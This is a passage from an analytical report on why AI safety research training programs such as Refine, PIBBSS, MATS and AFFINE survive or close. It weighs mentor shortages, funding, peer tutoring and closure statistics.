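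Even a documented loss of funding wouldn't necessarily support the argument. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a grant it had recommended to John Wentworth, one of the best-known conceptual researchers. The fund cited his public statements and didn't criticize his research, which it had been ready to fund a few days earlier.

AFFINE may provide a better test of whether legibility determines if such programs survive. Its organizers hope to hold another seminar as early as the end of 2026 and want to add a fellowship for long, slow thinking. They would be asking funders to pay for many months of work that may produce nothing the funders can check. If funders refuse and AFFINE publishes their reasons, those reasons will be the first direct evidence on the question.

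## Too few mentors for theoretical work

Grantmakers rely on established theorists to vouch for newcomers, and the same few people are best placed to mentor them. After its first fellowship, in 2022, PIBBSS considered running part of the program without mentors, mainly because "mentorship is scarce in the field". AFFINE's organizers cited the same shortage as one reason for having participants teach each other. The shortage is probably real, but it better explains why programs stay small than why they close.

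### What a mentor does

In an apprenticeship program, the mentor supplies the research question. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe how MATS put together its winter 2023–24 round. MATS chose the mentors first, considering among other things how much each agenda might reduce catastrophic risk and what trusted experts thought of it. The mentors limited how many scholars they would take, and MATS divided its places among them. The mentors then chose from 429 applicants, usually by setting them difficult questions and tasks. Their acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

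If a mentor drops out of a program like this, their scholars lose both a supervisor and a project. The program may also lose funding, because the amount MATS could raise depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about its mentors.

In an incubator like Refine, the participants bring the ideas and a generalist such as Shimi helps them find the flaws. A shortage of theorists with research agendas should therefore have hurt Refine much less than MATS. Refine might have had fewer outside experts to comment on its results, but every participant would still have had a project.

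A shortage of mentors could still explain why Refine closed if generalists were also scarce. A generalist has to follow several unrelated arguments, find the weak assumption in each, and know the literature well enough to tell whether someone has already tried the idea. A theorist who has spent ten years on one agenda may not be good at this. But Shimi never said he had looked for another generalist and failed to find one, and his own decision to stop is weak evidence of how many other people could have done the job.

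### How many hours a cohort needs

PIBBSS ran a 12-week program in 2022 with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. In 2023, it had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Most of those mentors took one fellow, some took two, and "a handful" of fellows worked without a mentor.

One of the 2023 mentors described meetings in which the fellow went through the past week's findings, so weekly meetings were probably common. If each fellow's mentor spent an hour a week on the meeting and another hour reading drafts and answering messages, the 2022 cohort would have needed 480 hours of mentoring, or about 34 per mentor. The 2023 cohort would have needed 336 hours, or about 31 per mentor. The 2023 total would have been 432 hours if every fellow had had a mentor.

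Here is the weekly load under the same assumption for four cohorts:

| Cohort | Participants with a mentor | Mentors | Participants per mentor | Hours a week per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS 2022 | 20 | 14 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| PIBBSS 2023 | About 14 | 11 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| MATS winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Refine | 5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The figure for Refine is probably too low, since conversation with Shimi was most of what the program offered. An incubator of this kind needs far fewer mentors than an apprenticeship program, but much more from each. PIBBSS had three fewer mentors in its second year and took two fewer fellows, while Refine couldn't have run with even one fewer mentor.

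Mentoring takes thirty-odd hours over a summer, which isn't much to ask of someone once, but a program soon has to ask the same people again. Rocket and colleagues estimate that the whole field has about 500 technical researchers. Mikhail, who wrote a beginner's guide to AI safety fellowships, estimates that more than 80% of full-time researchers do empirical work. Together these figures suggest at most 100 theorists. If a third of them are experienced enough to supervise somebody, the pool is about 33 people. That is enough to mentor two cohorts the size of PIBBSS's first, with five people left over.

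Seven of the 23 mentors in the MATS round had mentored there before. If PIBBSS filled the same share of its places with returning mentors, it would need 14 new people in its first year and about ten in each later year, and would run out of new mentors during the third. But if only one theorist in ten can supervise, the pool is ten people, which is too few for even one cohort. These numbers are very rough, and they leave out other programs recruiting the same people and the new mentors who enter the field each year.

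There is some evidence that programs kept asking the same people. All five of the established researchers who had agreed to look at work from Refine have also been listed as mentors for MATS or AFFINE. But of the 19 people who mentored at AFFINE's 2026 seminar, only Kosoy was also on the MATS list for winter 2023–24. Three of the other 18 were on AFFINE's own core team, and how many of the other 15 count as part of the mentor pool depends on how senior a mentor has to be.

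### Whether MATS and PIBBSS covered Refine's ground

When Shimi closed Refine, he expected MATS to do much of its job and hoped PIBBSS would reach people from outside the usual communities. Lists of mentors and projects are a good way to check whether this happened, because a program rarely advertises a project until someone has agreed to supervise it.

In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collected the public lists of projects and mentors from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labeled each entry by research theme. Garg, who had been applying to such programs, treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what newcomers should learn. A count like this probably understates the supply of theoretical mentoring somewhat. An experimenter can advertise a project with a model, a method and a question, but a theorist who is willing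 to supervise a good student may have nothing so definite to list.

Mikhail reports that most fellowship teams, like most researchers, do empirical work. Mikhail's guide counts only mathematical research as theory, which leaves out much conceptual work done by argument.

Even a small share of MATS scholars is a large group compared with Refine. If a fifth of the 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 had worked on theory, that would have been about 13 people, while Refine had five. A fifth is plausible because, on a generous count, about six of the 23 mentors worked mainly on theory, including Kosoy, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, and Caspar Oesterheld, who studies decision theory and game theory. Only two or three of the six worked on agent foundations. In mid-2022 MATS had seven mentors, and at least two of them, Wentworth and Hubinger, did conceptual work. The share of theorists had therefore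 changed little, and their number had probably grown, although Wentworth wasn't on the later list.

Rocket and colleagues found that 52% of the scholars' presentations at the end of the round were about interpretability, an experimental field, and MATS planned to reduce that share in later rounds. MATS did consider whether a mentor's agenda might "catalyze a paradigm shift, if necessary", which is close to what Shimi cared about. But this criterion applied to the mentor's agenda, so a newcomer with an unusual idea still needed to find a mentor who wanted to work on it.

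Several researchers thought the result was poor. In comments on AFFINE's funding proposal on Manifund, Lucius Bushnaq wrote that MATS graduates often seemed not to have heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. Kaarel Hänni thought nearly all training programs produced conference papers of little value and coders for AI labs, and named PIBBSS as the main exception. Both were encouraging donors to fund AFFINE and later mentored there, so they aren't neutral. Paul Rapoport, who had taken part in both MATS and PIBBSS, also supported the proposal but had a fairly high opinion of the existing programs. He expected AFFINE to be at least half as promising per person as MATS and perhaps three quarters as promising as PIBBSS.

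PIBBSS came closer to what Shimi had hoped for. Its first cohort included about five philosophers, four neuroscientists, three biologists and two economists. It did badly at attracting legal theorists, political theorists and others from the theoretical social sciences, and in 2023 most fellows again studied biological rather than social systems. Shimi had felt the lack of sociologists and linguists in particular, so PIBBSS only partly filled the gap.

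The 2023 fellows did a good deal of conceptual work. Martín Soto looked for a decision-making algorithm to satisfy a set of informally stated requirements, found one that met many of them, and worked out where the requirements conflict. Cecilia Wood studied agents that can rewrite their own goals. Aysja Johnson argued that some ways of dividing up the world use less of an organism's resources, such as energy, and that agents will therefore favor them.

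The fellows without mentors are the closest thing to a continuation of Refine. They pursue their own questions, and there are only a handful a year, about as many as in Refine's only cohort. PIBBSS thought the arrangement had worked well and could ease the shortage of mentors. But it let people work alone only if it was excited about their idea and had evidence that they could manage without supervision. Its typical fellow that year was finishing a PhD or already a postdoc, and the average fellow had about three more years of research experience than in 2022. The year before, fellows with little experience had struggled and needed more structure.

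PIBBSS also took over some of the mentors' work. Every fellow wrote three reports, at the start, middle and end, setting out a goal, a plan and what might go wrong. Organizers read drafts and met fellows from time to time, and running the program took the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. PIBBSS could therefore manage with fewer mentors if it had experienced fellows and paid organizers. Refine was for people who wanted to become independent researchers but mostly weren't yet. Neither MATS nor PIBBSS has offered such people much chance to start from their own ideas.

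### AFFINE's peer tutoring

AFFINE tried to spread a few mentors over many newcomers. Its creator, Mateusz Bagiński, had been a PIBBSS fellow in 2024. The plan on Manifund was for about 35 people, and 30 came. The planned budget was $179,520, or roughly $5,100 per planned participant for a month with food and lodging.

The original plan put participants into fixed groups of three to five from the second week. Linda Linsefors, who had advised the organizers, thought fixed groups were a mistake for this program. Another organizer, who goes by plex, also preferred looser groups. In plex's view, people who were there mainly to learn existing material should keep mixing, so that anyone who had learned a topic could tutor the next person.

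AFFINE built an app to help participants teach one another. It collected reading material and let participants mark publicly which topics they were able and willing to explain. Someone who wanted to understand a particular theorem could see who was offering to explain it and arrange a session. The organizers thought that teaching a subject forces people to rework their own understanding of it, and that too much guidance from one mentor would discourage participants from exploring. According to the organizers, participants learned mostly from one another.

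Mentors gave talks, ran workshops, and met participants individually. Some stayed throughout and others visited. According to AFFINE's later funding request on Manifund, planned talks and workshops filled four days of the week, and participants ran their own sessions on two more.

AFFINE had 19 mentors for 30 participants, or about 1.6 participants per mentor, which is close to PIBBSS's ratio, but many of its mentors needed to make only a short visit. A visit of three eight-hour days takes 24 hours, not far below the estimate for a PIBBSS mentor, but the visitor can reach thirty people instead of one or two. When the seminar drew more applications than expected, AFFINE added a free online version, without mentor-guided projects, for anybody who couldn't come.

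Peer tutoring works best when someone in the group already knows the answer. It is much less clear that peers can judge whether a new idea is any good. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about seven years on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out on Manifund that researchers get no direct feedback from the world about very powerful minds, so they have to create their own by reasoning. Learning to do this probably takes years, and Benson-Tilsen urged donors to fund the year-long fellowship that was supposed to follow the seminar. Shimi helped Refine's participants mainly by criticizing new ideas, which participants new to the subject can't easily do for each other.

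AFFINE's organizers reached a similar conclusion. After a month of peer learning, they wanted each participant next time to have a particular mentor to go to for open-ended guidance. They also want fewer scheduled activities and more time at whiteboards, so they still see a place for peer learning.

The organizers also said the seminar should have had a clear mission from the first day and begun with the hard problems and the failings of existing models. The app's reading material needed better organization, and the app should have matched people by how they understood a subject instead of by article. Some participants wanted to work in governance or public communication rather than research. The organizers first saw this as a flaw, then decided it was useful because those participants said the seminar had helped them much more than governance events had. The seminar may well have helped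 them, but that won't increase the number of theorists.

A month after the AFFINE seminar, participants were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. They rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10, on their long-term productivity at 8, and on their mental state at 8.1. These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. MATS is built around mentors, but its scholars were about as willing to recommend it (9.2 out of 10) as AFFINE participants were to recommend the seminar (9.1). Fewer than half of MATS scholars (38%) chose mentorship as the most valuable part of the program.

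In their funding request, written about a month after the seminar, the organizers said a second one was scheduled for January. They asked donors to pay three people the minimum wage for two months to recruit mentors and raise funds for it, and said PIBBSS's organizers were interested in collaborating. In early December 2026 the January seminar was still unconfirmed. It remained possible, since the first one had taken applications until about five weeks before it began.

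### People who can't mentor and people who won't

A short list of mentors can mean that few people are qualified or that qualified people are busy. If few were qualified, the organizer's files would show that they ran out of people to invite, and most of those invited might have accepted. If qualified people were busy, the files would show many invitations and many refusals, and higher pay, shorter visits or help with administration should persuade some of them to accept.

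People who do mentor seem fairly content with it. Ten of PIBBSS's 14 mentors in 2022 answered a survey, and eight of them thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, including six who thought it was better. Even if all four who didn't answer were unhappy, a majority was satisfied.

In winter 2023–24, 95% of MATS mentors said that taking another scholar would slow down their own projects. MATS gave them research managers to help, but the typical mentor reported gaining only about four productive hours from this, far fewer than a scholar takes. MATS therefore calls mentor time its limiting constraint. But Rocket and colleagues also report that MATS couldn't afford as many scholars that winter as its mentors wanted, even after it cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which made room for about 18 more people. Money, rather than mentors'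 time, was therefore the limit in that round, at least for the program as a whole.

Both surveys asked only people who had agreed to mentor. Somebody who turned down PIBBSS because of a paper deadline isn't in them.

While applications were open, AFFINE advertised 12 mentors, including Byrnes, Kumar and Elliott Thornley. Only five of them are on its list of people who mentored. AFFINE gave no reasons, and some of the other seven may have helped in other ways. It also found 14 other mentors. If they were as well suited as the seven they replaced, the problem looks more like a lack of time among mentors than a lack of candidates.

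A good theorist may also be a poor teacher of theory. Johannes C. Mayer, an alignment researcher, commented on AFFINE's first proposal and complained that it didn't explain how people become good at this research. In Mayer's experience, newcomers avoid the hard problem by picking an easier one or by going off to study mathematics, where the path is clear. Mayer had tried to teach people to face the problem but couldn't get them to try seriously. Mayer knew of only one person, Wentworth at MATS, who had thought hard about teaching these skills and tried it at some scale. Bagiński replied that AFFINE would work on these skills, but expected most participants not to acquire them. Mayer later mentored at the seminar.

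Ordinary supervision of theoretical projects therefore seems to be limited mostly by time and money. There may be a real lack of people who can teach newcomers to find and test their own questions, which is the skill an incubator needs most. Neither shortage is documented as the cause of a closure. No organizer of a program that ended has blamed a lack of mentors, and PIBBSS, which reported a shortage, took slightly fewer fellows and let some work alone.

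Incubators can also add to the supply of mentors. Linsefors went through Refine in 2022 and mentored at AFFINE four years later. Two other AFFINE mentors, Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer (known as Ouro), weren't in Refine but came from Orthogonal, which Refine participant Tamsin Leake had founded. Some of them might have become mentors without Refine, but if a program with five participants helped produce even one or two mentors, it replaced a good part of the mentoring it used.

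## Whether conceptual programs close sooner than others

Conceptual programs may not close unusually often, though all of these explanations assume they do. Several empirical programs from the same years also stopped after one or two cohorts, and there are too few programs of either kind to show a real difference. Whether a program had its own team seems to have mattered more than its subject. Programs with their own teams lasted, while research organizations dropped the ones they ran on the side. PIBBSS had its own team and has kept a large share of conceptual work going since 2022.

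### Nine programs from 2021 to 2024

At least nine AI safety programs that started between 2021 and 2024 put selected participants through weeks or months of training or research and have usable records of how often they ran. This comparison excludes Moonshot, AFFINE and the Groundless residency because they started in 2025 or later and have had little time to reach a third cohort.

| Program | First run | Main subject | Cohorts by December 2026 | Closed after one or two? |
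|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | 2022 | Conceptual | 1 | Yes |
| CAIS Philosophy Fellowship | 2023 | Conceptual | 1 | Apparently |
| PIBBSS fellowship | 2022 | Conceptual, later more mixed | 5, and a sixth under way | No |
| MATS | 2021–22 | Mixed | About 11 | No |
| MLAB | 2022 | Empirical | 2 | Yes |
| REMIX | 2022–23 | Empirical | 1 | Yes |
| ML Safety Scholars | 2022 | Empirical | 1 known | Probably |
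| ARENA | 2022–23 | Empirical | 9 | No |
| Astra Fellowship | By early 2024 | Mixed | At least 2 | No |

ARENA has the most reliable count of rounds. ARENA (2025) reports six completed rounds before January 2026. The ninth ended on 6 November, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people trying to enter the field. The MATS round starting in January 2027 seems to be the twelfth by the program's own numbering. Astra, a Berkeley fellowship for people moving into AI safety, had taken in former PIBBSS fellows by early 2024 and had another cohort in January 2026.

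The most doubtful entry is ML Safety Scholars, a summer program in which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) taught students about machine learning safety. CAIS's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* (2022) reports 63 graduates and suggests improvements for a future round. It is unclear whether CAIS ever held one, so the comparison is worth making both with and without the program counted as closed.

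### Redwood's two short-lived programs

Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that mostly does experimental work on AI safety, ran the two clearest cases of short-lived empirical programs. Its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) taught machine learning skills useful in alignment research. The first round, in January 2022, had 28 participants. Redwood's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* reported that participants had rated it highly and that several were already working full-time on alignment. Redwood ran a three-week second round that August but did not run a third.

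It is unclear why MLAB stopped, but it was probably not because the program was unpopular. After MLAB stopped, ARENA based the curriculum for its second round partly on MLAB's. This is close to absorption by another program, which none of the conceptual cases shows.

The Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX) was more like an apprenticeship. In the winter of 2022–23, it brought in 30 to 50 junior people to work out how language models produce particular behaviors. Redwood Research told applicants that they didn't need to bring their own plans and that its staff would direct the research by default.

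By then the staff were losing faith in interpretability research. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Redwood had found a way to score explanations of a network's behavior, but explanations that researchers had already proposed scored unimpressively. During a week's break in the program, around December 2022, Shlegeris wondered whether the approach made sense and became steadily more skeptical. Both men now think Redwood probably shouldn't have worked on interpretability at all.

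Redwood had little reason to recruit a second REMIX group for research it no longer believed in, though it doesn't say outright that this is why the program ran only once. Money may also have played a part, since the FTX Future Fund had promised Redwood $6.6 million that never arrived. But Redwood had also received $20 million from Open Philanthropy, so it could probably have afforded another round.

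REMIX complicates the argument about legible output. Redwood's experiments quickly produced clear but discouraging numbers. A conceptual program with an equally poor idea might have taken years to discover that the idea was poor, and might have lasted longer as a result.

### What the counts can prove

Suppose, as an invented example, that 3 of 4 conceptual programs closed early and only 4 of 10 others did. With so few programs, chance could easily produce a gap as wide as 75% versus 40%. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely that is. There are 1,001 ways to choose four of the 14 programs, and 280 of them include at least three of the seven that closed. If closure were unrelated to program type, a result at least this unfavorable to conceptual programs would therefore occur about 28% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they treat a difference as real.

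Two of the three conceptual programs closed early, as did three of the other six. This is weak evidence that conceptual programs close sooner. If three of the nine programs were picked at random, at least two of them would be programs that closed early about 60% of the time (50 of the 84 possible sets).

The answer depends partly on which programs count as conceptual. PIBBSS has always drawn on several sciences, so it could be classed as non-conceptual. MATS could count as conceptual, because the LTFF described its first grant for the program as paying for mentorship in alignment theory. Skills courses such as ARENA can reuse their exercises, so they may be a poor comparison for research programs.

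| Way of counting | Conceptual closures | Other closures | Chance of at least this many conceptual closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 2 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 60% |
| PIBBSS moved to the other group | 2 of 2 | 3 of 7 | 28% |
| MATS moved to the conceptual group | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 83% |
| Skills courses left out | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 50% |
| ML Safety Scholars treated as continuing | 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 40% |

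None of these comes near 5%, and if MATS counts as conceptual, the conceptual programs did slightly better than the others.

This doesn't show that the two kinds of program close equally often. With three conceptual programs and six others, the test could have found a statistically significant difference only if all three conceptual programs had closed and at most one of the others had. Even if conceptual programs really close early 80% of the time and others 40%, a very large difference, a sample of this size would detect it only about 12% of the time. If the observed rates stayed the same, it would take roughly 45 conceptual programs and 90 others to bring the p-value down to 5%, and the field has probably never had that many.

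### Programs that disappeared without a notice

Programs that left no record could change these numbers, and they probably aren't missing equally from both groups. cleverhack's directory includes only programs that are still operating. It lists LASR Labs in London and the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, both research programs with cohorts planned for 2027, but doesn't give their start dates. If both belong in the comparison, the share of non-conceptual programs that closed falls to 3 of 8 and the probability to 42%. But adding programs only from a list of those still operating makes empirical programs look more durable than they are.

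This report looks at the conceptual programs Refine and the CAIS fellowship because they had stopped, and nobody has searched as carefully for closed empirical programs. Both make the difference between the groups look larger than it is.

On the other hand, a conceptual program with five participants and no retrospective could easily be missing from the records. If PIBBSS counts as conceptual, it would take thirteen missing early closures among conceptual programs, and none among the others, to bring the probability just below 5% and change the result. That would be a lot for such a small field. If PIBBSS belongs in the other group, four would be enough, which is easier to believe.

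But small empirical programs can be forgotten too. Organizers in Oxford advertised a two-week version of MLAB for about ten people, and few accounts of the field mention it. Each forgotten empirical closure would raise the number of forgotten conceptual closures needed to show that conceptual programs close sooner. The best way to settle this would be to find out what happened to every program in a directory compiled in 2022 or 2023, because whoever compiled it couldn't have known which programs would last.

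### Side projects and programs with their own teams

Among the nine programs, early closure tracks who ran the program much more closely than whether it was conceptual. All five that closed early were side projects of their organizations. Conjecture ran Refine, CAIS ran the philosophy fellowship and ML Safety Scholars, and Redwood ran MLAB and REMIX. MATS, ARENA and PIBBSS each had a team that existed largely to run the program. Astra fits this second group reasonably well, since it belongs to Constellation, which provides shared offices and runs programs for people in the field.

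If closures fell at random, the chance of all five landing on the five side projects would be 1 in 126, or 0.8%. That figure makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because this way of dividing the programs was chosen after their fates were known, and trying enough divisions of nine programs will turn up one that fits. The closures also aren't five independent events, since two were at CAIS and two at Redwood. Counting each host once gives 1 in 35, or about 3%. Counting every program separately but treating Astra as a side project that survived gives about 5%.

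Survival may also lead to a dedicated team, rather than the other way around. MATS began with a grant of $3,600 to one organizer and acquired a large staff because it kept succeeding. A program that closes after one summer never gets the chance to grow this way. Showing that a dedicated team helps a program survive would require comparing programs by the teams they had at the start.

Refine and ARENA both started small, and both relied on Conjecture for legal status and administration. Refine's only organizer was also leading one of Conjecture's research teams. ARENA had its own organizers and continued, later running its courses at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office. The two programs also differed in subject, so the comparison can't prove that ARENA continued because of its team, but it does show that a program hosted by Conjecture could survive.

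### How PIBBSS kept going

PIBBSS, which renamed itself Principles of Intelligence but kept the old name for its fellowship, didn't start out fully independent. PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems* lists three partners for the first fellowship: existential risk initiatives in Switzerland and at Stanford, and a research center at Charles University in Prague. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of PIBBSS* records a $186,000 grant from Jaan Tallinn, made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second round of 2023 to Epistea, a Czech charity, on PIBBSS's behalf. PIBBSS therefore relied on other organizations' legal status and contacts, much as Refine did, but its organizers weren't also trying to run a research team for their host.

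The 2023 fellowship also had two leaders, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, who shared the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs and paid or persuaded other people to help review applications, lead reading groups and build software. In June 2024, as the third fellowship was starting, Ammann left the leadership to work on a research program called Safeguarded AI. Nešić stayed, Lucas Teixeira led the research side, and a newly hired program director, Clem von Stengel, looked after that summer's fellows. Refine, by contrast, ended when Shimi went back to research.

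PIBBSS judged its first year by a standard it could partly meet. It thought at least 6 to 10 of its 20 fellows in 2022 had made interesting progress on promising research, and at least 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk. It put a lack of concrete output first on its list of failings, then applied for funding to run the program again. Shimi had asked for radically new agendas and counted none, so by his main measure he had no partial success to build on.

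PIBBSS's organizers blamed the lack of output partly on academic habits. Fellows often aimed for papers, which take longer than forum posts, so little was ready by the end of the summer. The next year's program ended with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. PIBBSS credited its new project reports with increasing the amount and quality of legible research.

The closed conceptual programs had only some of these features. Refine had regular blog post days, but its participants were mostly less experienced than PIBBSS's 2023 fellows. CAIS's fellows were academics who produced papers quickly, but that wasn't enough to secure a second cohort. Neither program had its own team or a second known funder.

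PIBBSS had several funders. The LTFF paid for the first fellowship, granting $305,000 for it in January 2022, according to Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy later recommended a grant of $239,000. After the 2024 round, PIBBSS thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the LTFF, the Foresight Institute and a funder of research on cooperative AI. It didn't name Open Philanthropy that year, so it may have operated in 2024 without money from its largest supporter.

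PIBBSS cut the closing retreat to save money, later regretted it, and wouldn't formally open the 2025 fellowship until it had confirmed funding. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended the three grants that Good Ventures lists for that fellowship. They totaled $1,686,290, about seven times its earlier grant.

PIBBSS paid its fellows about as much as Refine did, so low pay doesn't explain why it outlasted Refine. In 2022 each of its 20 fellows received $3,000 a month, which came to $180,000 in stipends over three months. PIBBSS was four times the size of Refine and still found the money for a second round.

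### Whether PIBBSS survived by becoming less conceptual

PIBBSS was never purely conceptual, since most of its first fellows were scientists, but it moved closer to experiments on current AI. In late 2023 it began favoring more concrete research directions, and in January 2024 it took on several full-time research affiliates. PIBBSS (2024) promoted the affiliate program to donors on Manifund partly by citing work by Adam Shai and colleagues, who had found signs of a mathematically described structure of beliefs inside transformers, the networks behind most language models.

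The fellowship also moved toward machine learning. In the discussion under *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ammann favored making about 10–15% of a cohort empirical machine learning researchers or projects, and said that above 20% the program might lose something essential. Of the twelve projects PIBBSS lists for 2024, at least three, or a quarter, were plainly experimental. Matthew Clarke measured which features inside a language model tend to occur together, Baram Sosis tested ways of measuring what a model believes while it reasons, and Aron Vallinder studied how cooperation evolves among language models. Several other projects concerned current networks. PIBBSS reported more engagement with present-day machine learning than in 2023 and wanted a better balance between technical and theoretical work in 2025.

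The 2024 cohort still did plenty of theory. Magdalena Wache worked out a mathematical account of how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another, and Mateusz Bagiński, who later created AFFINE, studied the basic concepts of mind and agency. The 2023 cohort had already included experiments with language models as well as work on decision theory, so what changed in 2024 was the proportion of theory to experiments.

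PIBBSS's leaders attributed the change to their views on how research makes progress. Ammann wanted theories that made testable predictions about real systems. Teixeira preferred quick feedback from current AI systems to the traditional sequence in which philosophers clarify a problem, mathematicians formalize it and engineers build something. But he didn't want to limit the fellowship to his own taste, and he saw a case for hosting research without quick experiments, particularly after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed direction.

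Ryan Kidd suspected that a turn toward mainstream interpretability might also bring in more funding. *Why I funded PIBBSS* warned that the turn would still be a mistake, because the field needed somewhere for strange ideas. There is one clear sign that funding influenced the program's subjects. In its 2024 review, PIBBSS planned to look for funders who would support particular research directions. By January 2025 it had added a track on cooperation between AI systems, supported by the Cooperative AI Foundation according to the foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. Research on cooperation can be entirely theoretical, though, so the track needn't have made PIBBSS less conceptual.

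The timing counts against the idea that experiments kept PIBBSS open. Refine and the CAIS fellowship both stopped after their first cohort. PIBBSS received grants from the LTFF and Open Philanthropy in March 2023 and ran another cohort that summer, before its main change of direction. By then it had promised to produce results that were easier to communicate and to teach fellows more about current machine learning, which may have reassured funders. But the 2023 fellowship still paid people to work on self-modifying agents and the nature of abstraction.

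The change could have mattered more for the large grants of 2025, but Open Philanthropy's description of them gives no sign that it did. Open Philanthropy used the same words for those grants as for the earlier $239,000, saying that fellows would study parallels between natural and artificial intelligence and look for insights relevant to safety. This is only modest evidence, because grantmakers often reuse descriptions. The grants also came from the part of Open Philanthropy that paid to bring people into the field. PIBBSS could point to a law professor who had moved into AI safety and to former fellows working at other safety organizations, whatever that part of the funder thought of their theories.

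By 2026 the organization had expanded both its technical work and its fellowship. Principles of Intelligence advertised postdoctoral jobs on the mathematics of interpretability, with salaries of 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars. The fellowship added its first winter cohort, which is in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS (2026) planned for about 20 fellows and invited applications from scientists, philosophers, political theorists, linguists and humanities scholars. Some of the more technical work has therefore developed alongside the fellowship, which still recruits widely enough to take the sociologists and linguists Shimi had wanted for Refine.
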